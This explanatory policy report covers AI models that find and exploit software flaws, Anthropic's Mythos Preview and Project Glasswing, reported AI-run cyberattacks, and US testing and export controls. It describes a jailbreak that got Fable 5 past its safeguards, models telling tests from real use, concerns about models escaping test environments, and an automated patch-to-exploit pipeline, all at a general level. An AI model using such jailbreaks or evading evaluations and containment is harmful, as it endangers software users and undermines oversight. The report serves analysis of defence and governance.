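# National standards and independent evaluation for AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

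## AI models that can hack, and what governments can do about them

Some AI models can now find flaws in software, write working attacks on those flaws and break into computer networks with little human help. A cyber-capable model is one that can do a substantial part of this work. Companies use these models to repair their software before anyone attacks it, while criminals and state-backed hackers use them to attack. Authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have begun to respond by testing the models, setting minimum security rules, requiring incident reports and helping organisations that cannot defend themselves. Judging these responses requires knowing what happens to a software flaw between its discovery and its repair.

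### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit because they give an attacker too little control to do anything useful.

Researchers find software flaws by reading code by hand or by running tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and detect crashes. A well-meaning finder then confirms that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is and reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteer group that looks after the software. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, which users then have to install. Installation takes time because technical staff often test a patch first for fear of crashing their systems, and many fixes require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit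 new flaws in hours* (2026). By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainer finishes early.

A flaw that attackers find before the software's maintainer knows about it is called a zero-day. Attackers can also wait for the patch and attack those who have not yet installed it, in which case the flaw is called an N-day. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim had not patched.

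AI models can now find software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic placed a program in a sealed environment and gave their model, Claude Mythos Preview, a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out possible flaws, ran the program to check them and wrote a report with a demonstration. A further run of the model then filtered out trivial findings. One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code checked only one end of a range of numbers in incoming messages, and a second mistake let an invalid value at the other end crash the machine. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

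Models can also sort bug reports, draft patches and write exploits, but people still have to confirm flaws, report them and release fixes, and that work has piled up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that, as of 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity across more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The number was low partly because the 90-day disclosure window was still open, and partly because maintainers could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses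 repairing their own code moved much faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model.

### One analysis, two uses

A skill is dual-use when it serves both defence and attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could come from the code's owner or from an intruder at the start of a breach. A user's stated purpose does little to distinguish the two. In another example from the paper, three frontier models (models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) refused one request but carried out another for identical actions because the opening words differed.

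Developers cannot easily train a model to patch software flaws without also making it better at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its abilities to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and observe that the same gains improved both its patching and its exploiting.

A published patch can help both defenders and attackers. When Mozilla repairs its Firefox browser, the changed lines appear in its public code before users receive the update. Defenders can study those lines to check the repair, but attackers can compare them with the old code to find the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave 18 Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. The patch for that flaw had been public for 18 days before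 Mozilla released the version containing it. The team then tried 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows, a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The model again built eight exploits. Each cost about $2,000 and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Defenders used to have more time to install patches. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw behind it. Today Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices. Xiao and colleagues calculate that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any device received the update. Microsoft had also rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploitable in practice, but the model triggered 13 of those 14. An operator who uses such ratings to decide what to patch first may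 leave the wrong machines until last.

The developer ran these tests on its own model, and they cover one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against only the browser's script engine, and a real attacker must also find targets, reach them and avoid detection. But writing exploits was the stage that depended most on scarce experts. Now that this expertise is no longer scarce, the outcome depends largely on who has access to a capable model and whether the defender or the attacker acts first.

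### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. (Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, are separate models.) Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is independent of Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

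Anthropic also held back most of what the model had found, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch on the day of the announcement. It published only digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Once a report is released, anyone can use its fingerprint to verify that Anthropic already had the document in April. Until then, outsiders have to trust much of what the company says.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) restricted a model to trusted partners, meaning organisations that receive access before any general release. Eleven joined at the launch: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software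 also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. This split looks lopsided because the backlog is in fixing flaws, while the credits mostly pay for finding them and only the donations help the people who must fix them.

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved existing members into the top end of a wider programme, which has three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

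The case for this arrangement is that a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who runs it. Its weakness is that a private company decided who would get access first. The eleven launch partners included no hospitals or utilities, and a head start helps such organisations only once they have installed the resulting patches. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be better suited to run the work in the long term. The head start may also be short. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos Preview, though finding a bug is easier than exploiting it.

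### What attackers have done with AI

Laboratory results show what attackers could do. The broadest survey of what they had done by early 2026 is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. In one case from November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. The researchers knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and they left open whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. A rise in recorded attacks may reflect greater use of AI, but it may also reflect better detection.

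The finding about full automation held for nine months. In May 2026 Google described what it believed to be the first zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. The criminals' own errors probably spoiled their plan to use it widely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). CyberInsider reported that by the third quarter Google had seen one attacker use a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing campaign in under six hours. On 16 November, Google announced what its analysts consider the first attack that AI ran end to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches widely used software for new patches, infers the flaw from each change, drafts an exploit and launches it. Xiao and colleagues had tested this method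 in June, and the attackers used it against French media, entertainment and education websites. Their system combined frontier models with models running on their own machines, which no provider can cut off.

Google's evidence has gaps. The company named no group or state, and it inferred the attackers' language from comments in their code. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025, but the count does not separate AI's contribution from other causes. Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs much of the web, patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

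Governments and victims have also begun to report cases. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, which covers services such as power, water, hospitals and payments whose failure would endanger the public. Microsoft has linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

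The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* had collected 289 reported cases by 17 November 2026, 177 of them from that year and 80 from 2025. Its compilers grade 146 as confirmed. They list 25 in which AI ran the attack on its own, so whether Google's case was the first depends on what counts as an attack without human help. They warn that they count published reports, and 201 of the cases rest on a single independent publisher. It seems safe to conclude that AI-run attacks on real targets now happen, but nobody can yet say how common they are.

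### Four kinds of measure

Governments can use four main kinds of measure. The second, the minimum security baseline, covers two different duties, which the table lists separately.

| Measure | What it consists of | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | A body other than the developer tests what a model can do | The developer, who has to provide access |
| Minimum security baseline for developers | The least protection for a model's parameters and for the systems that train and test it | The developer |
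| Minimum security baseline for likely targets | The least protection for an organisation's own networks and data | Infrastructure operators and other organisations in a defined group, including users of AI |
| Incident reporting | A duty or practice of telling an authority about a defined kind of event within a set time | The developer, the user of AI or the operator, depending on the event |
| Support for weak sectors | Money, staff, tools or early access to models | Nobody, though recipients may have to accept conditions |

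Independent evaluation can provide more trustworthy information about a new model, because the developer knows the most about it but also profits from releasing it. Almost every figure on Mythos Preview, for example, comes from Anthropic. Outside testing has limits, however. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have gotten some models to show greater hacking ability than pre-release tests measured, and that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing also restrains no one unless someone has the power to delay or restrict a release based on the results.

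The baseline for developers is meant to prevent models from being stolen or escaping. A model's parameters are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If stolen, a restricted model would become something like an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer could not later withdraw access. A developer must also prevent a model from leaving its test environment while it practises attacks.

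The baseline for likely targets is meant to protect organizations that these measures do not help, such as a water company whose server lacks last month's patch. Standards bodies already recommend the controls it usually includes, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and full activity logs. As Anthropic points out, these controls do not depend on any one patch arriving in time. They also work whichever model the attacker uses, including an open-weight model from a foreign developer the government cannot regulate.

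Incident reporting would fill the gap in the evidence on real attacks. An authority would learn from these reports that an operator has suffered a breach, a developer has lost control of a model, or a company's AI agent has damaged someone else's system. Disclosure of a flaw, by contrast, alerts a maintainer to a weakness that perhaps nobody has used. With incident reports, an authority can warn the next target and, over time, count attacks directly instead of relying on press releases. Much depends on how a reportable incident is defined, because a hospital can report a break-in without ever learning that AI was behind it.

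The case for supporting weak sectors is that some organisations could not meet a stricter duty, however clearly the law stated it. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows, or software that only the vendor can change, and Xiao and colleagues expect them to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. A small hospital may have nobody to install the patch. Ordering it to patch within days adds a legal problem to the technical one, unless somebody also supplies the staff or the money.

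## The United States' classified test before release

The United States government tests cyber-capable models before release under a voluntary scheme that President Donald Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. His instructions to federal agencies are in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2 of the order covers repairing software and helping small hospitals, banks and utilities. Section 3 covers the models and gives the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, the main say over which ones need special handling.

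### What section 3 requires

Three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme: the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps protect civilian networks). They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

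The agencies' first job was to develop a classified benchmark, a standard test of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold on it. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as a model that scores above that threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director decides. Just after the passage on the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the director, who must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. That could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator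 Ted Budd took the order to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides when to share the assessments. Most commentators assume that the director at least makes the final decision on each model.

The departments also had to design a framework that developers may join. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, this period ends when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

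The section's last clause rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Trump could hardly have created one by this order anyway. As the law and policy site Just Security points out, compulsory licensing would need a basis in statute, and the order invokes none.

### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose an American company is finishing a model called Kestrel, which writes exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The company keeps the model's parameters to itself and plans to give the first outside users access on 1 October.

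In August, the company asks the government whether Kestrel is covered, because it cannot look up the threshold. The order is vague about what happens next. It provides for government access to models that are already covered, but officials can hardly score a model without test results. Presumably the company lets them test Kestrel at this stage or gives them its own results.

The NSA director finds that Kestrel exceeds the threshold. The company learns this but may not learn the score or the reasons. From 1 September, officials can examine the model under rules that cover confidentiality, security, insider threats, intellectual property and what the government may use the model for. Meanwhile, the company and the officials choose the first partners, perhaps a large bank and a maker of security software. The order gives two aims for this choice, secure innovation and better protection of critical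 infrastructure, but no criteria.

On 1 October, the partners receive Kestrel and start searching their systems for flaws. The order sets no length for this stage, and the company decides when to sell the model to everyone else.

If the officials conclude in September that Kestrel is too dangerous to release, Section 3 gives them no power to stop it. The company could ignore their advice, just as it could have skipped the whole process. But the government could still use other powers against the company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off public access to two Anthropic models. For that reason, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

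### The framework finished in August

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to read the framework. The official replied that the White House need not broadcast a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

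On 4 August, White House staff briefed a group of companies that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to TechCentral.ie. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but people familiar with the plans said on the day of the meeting that the companies had not yet seen the details (*Semafor's White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both accounts may be right if the final text differed from the draft.

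The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended briefings or heard about them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these sources describe a covered model as closed, having state-of-the-art capabilities and posing national security risks. The framework reportedly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". This description also doesn't match the order well, since the order mentions only cyber capabilities and a measured threshold. Developers who weren't at the briefings cannot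 tell whether the framework covers more than the order or the sources summarized it loosely.

Various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. These precautions matter because collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

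Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. A nearly finished model is closer to what users will receive, but testing it so late leaves little time to fix problems. Late testing also does little about the months in which a developer's own staff may already be using the model. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the 30-day review, but the published accounts do not make clear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's, in which case the rule would cover part of a gap that many earlier proposals left open.

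The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Pressure to publish it had grown by then. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that federal agencies had been sued, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from the left and right calling for publication. Several senators had also written to the administration for details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

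### Open-weight and Chinese models

According to Axios, the framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. The test therefore does not cover the models for which a mistake would be hardest to undo, since a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release.

There are still reasons for the exclusion. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and have little incentive to submit them to the NSA, so a voluntary test would burden mainly their American competitors. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He described limits on their use as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

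The administration has considered several such limits. One was an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would have cut off their American business unless they had a licence. Other officials considered an advisory against using the models. In August, Axios described the question as far from resolved.

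American developers of open-weight models are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a month of review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Nolan reports that some companies do not know whether they could volunteer a model for review. The White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, according to Stan, so they had little chance to ask.

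### CAISI's agreements and its missing reports

The government already had a body that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and independent of the developers whose models it tests. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The reason is probably an order from Trump, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Most accounts of the center's work use the older name.

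CAISI serves as industry's main point of contact for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 and agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports. Testers want such versions because, when a model refuses to write an exploit, they learn about its safeguards but not whether it could have written one.

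A group called TRAINS, which CAISI oversees, runs tests with staff from several departments and the NSA. TRAINS has not disclosed its benchmarks, but CAISI's public comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models gives some idea of the centre's methods. For that comparison, CAISI combined nine widely used public benchmarks, ranging from cybersecurity to mathematics, with one internal test in which a model had to rewrite software tools in a different programming language.

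The public record makes it hard to tell how much CAISI has tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. In May, the Commerce Department removed a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The public evaluations are mostly of Chinese models, and NIST lists at least five reports on these since September 2025.

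A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. People familiar with the matter expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Transformer, citing two sources of its own, also reported that the testing continued.

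The halt was partial. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That month it also published a test of Kimi K3 conducted jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute, and it later published a report on GLM-5.3. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it. Even the assessments of Chinese models have reportedly become narrower. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models.

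In the letter, Senator Budd supported the NSA's part in the order and wanted it to work with CAISI, but argued that CAISI should be allowed to publish its findings because they help other researchers improve their own tests. Published findings also help businesses choose a model. For example, CAISI had previously reported serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Those benefits would be lost if the results went only to officials and developers.

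CAISI's position was weak even before the order. It has about $15 million this year, and neither companies nor federal officials have to act on its findings. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the June export controls, but that the results had little influence on the decision.

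### What secrecy protects

The argument for a classified benchmark is that publishing it would make the scores less reliable. Suppose the test requires a model to break into a hundred flawed programs. If the NSA published the programs, solutions would soon circulate online and enter the training data of later models. A high score might then show only that a model had seen the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

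Publication could also help attackers. Realistic tests may rely on unpatched flaws or on methods that criminals have not yet tried. Even a list of results would show which model is best at breaking into each kind of system. The NSA has the expertise to build hard tests and the facilities to keep them secret, which a civilian body that relies on public benchmarks may lack.

These arguments justify keeping the test questions, the answers and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but they do much less to justify hiding the rest of the process. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical details should stay classified but points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, those rules have set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes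 a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know in advance whether to expect a review.

A public screen based on computing power has drawbacks too. Computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model with less of it, and cheap further training can add skills afterwards. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a sign that a model needs a closer look, followed by capability tests. That would give developers the warning they want without revealing the test.

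De Mooy also wants the government to publish rules for ending a review. If officials had not acted by the deadline, the developer could release the model. To restrict it for longer, the government would have to name the legal power it was using, give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority. Each year, it would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would not reveal how to hack anything, but they would show whether the government treated competing companies alike, which is hard to judge from press reports about individual models.

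### Who checks the NSA

If the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. For example, the benchmark might miss a dangerous skill or overrate a model that does well on tests but poorly against real networks. The Federation of American Scientists argues that combining the two roles weakens the scheme's credibility. Consulting other officials offers some check, but the order does not require their agreement.

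The NSA may also have reasons besides testing to want early access to these models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during review, but those limits are in the unpublished framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a rival bill, has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, Nolan reports.

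The Federation's proposal would add an outside assessment before government officials make the final decision. The defence department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines a service and federal officials then decide whether to authorise it.

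Kestrel's developer would then face one more examination before the NSA director decides. The Federation concedes that this takes time and money but considers the burden manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem, because a second team would have to share the same 30 days or start earlier, on a less finished model. The Congressional Research Service already lists as a possible weakness of the scheme that the review could be too short to identify the risks. The order also provides no new money.

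The centres would be independent of the developers, but less clearly independent of the NSA. They work for the defence department, which includes the NSA, and the Federation counts their existing ties to the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. Those ties would help the centres start quickly, but could also make them reluctant to tell an important client that its test is flawed. The centres seem likely to catch technical errors, but they would do less to reassure someone who suspects the government of favouring a company.

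The Federation's other proposal is more useful for that second worry. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published rules for choosing them. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration secretly giving a new model to one political party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other's. Without published criteria, an outsider could not show that such a choice broke the rules, and a water company that was turned down could not find out what it lacked. Writing the criteria would take some staff time at NIST, and publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

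## When the United States went beyond its voluntary scheme

The US government forced a developer to withdraw two models ten days after Executive Order 14409 was issued, before agencies had built the order's classified test. By the end of June, it had also persuaded a second developer to delay a release. In December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to halt a line of research. The Center for American Progress and other critics conclude that developers now need permission to release a frontier model, although the order rules out a mandatory licence. Whether they are right depends on what officials did in each case and what a company could have done if it disagreed.

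### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is newer than Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block requests to find or exploit software flaws. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

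At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to extracts in News Times (2026), the company needed a licence, until further notice, to export either model or give any "foreign person" access. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained. Its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview for the partners who had it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the models off the market for everyone and knew the order would have this effect.

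Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The second was a rule on goods that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

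Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The law firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreigner.

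The government could argue that giving someone access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because they could put a huge number of questions to it and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Export rules let foreigners in the United States receive a program's compiled code, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original source code from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling its authority plausible but the facts unclear.

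### What the government knew, and what Anthropic could contest

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote of the risk from foreign military intelligence but did not explain what those services could do with the models. Officials told Anthropic in conversation about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable 5. According to Transformer, one official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. These reasons call for different remedies, since Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could do little about the government's networks.

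Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the technique had only led Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all eight models that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. If those results are right, attackers could already get the same help from other models.

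Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but officials did not respond with their own results. When members of a House committee questioned him in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Transformer had described the decision as arbitrary, apparently prompted by Amazon's report and not based on any formal testing process. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong.

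The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first called to ask the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and gave no details. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and of failing to take the problem seriously. Officials also said they had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

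Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but ignoring the letter would have risked criminal and civil penalties. It complied and negotiated, but it had no written evidence to rebut or published conditions to meet. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked what criteria would restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an is-informed letter did not require one.

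Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, before any court had decided whether access to the model counts as an export.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to let its own foreign employees use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

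By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low for taking attackers beyond existing tools.

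Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Glasswing members that were not on the approved list waited longer, and Anthropic was still consulting the government about them on the day the controls ended. More than 80 security executives and experts had called for an end to the restrictions, and the think tank CEPA concluded that the order had ended up hurting cyber defenders. Losing Fable 5 probably mattered less for security work, since the model already refused many such tasks, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find a substitute overnight. The benefit to defenders was the repair of a weakness that may have been minor.

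### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While both Anthropic models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

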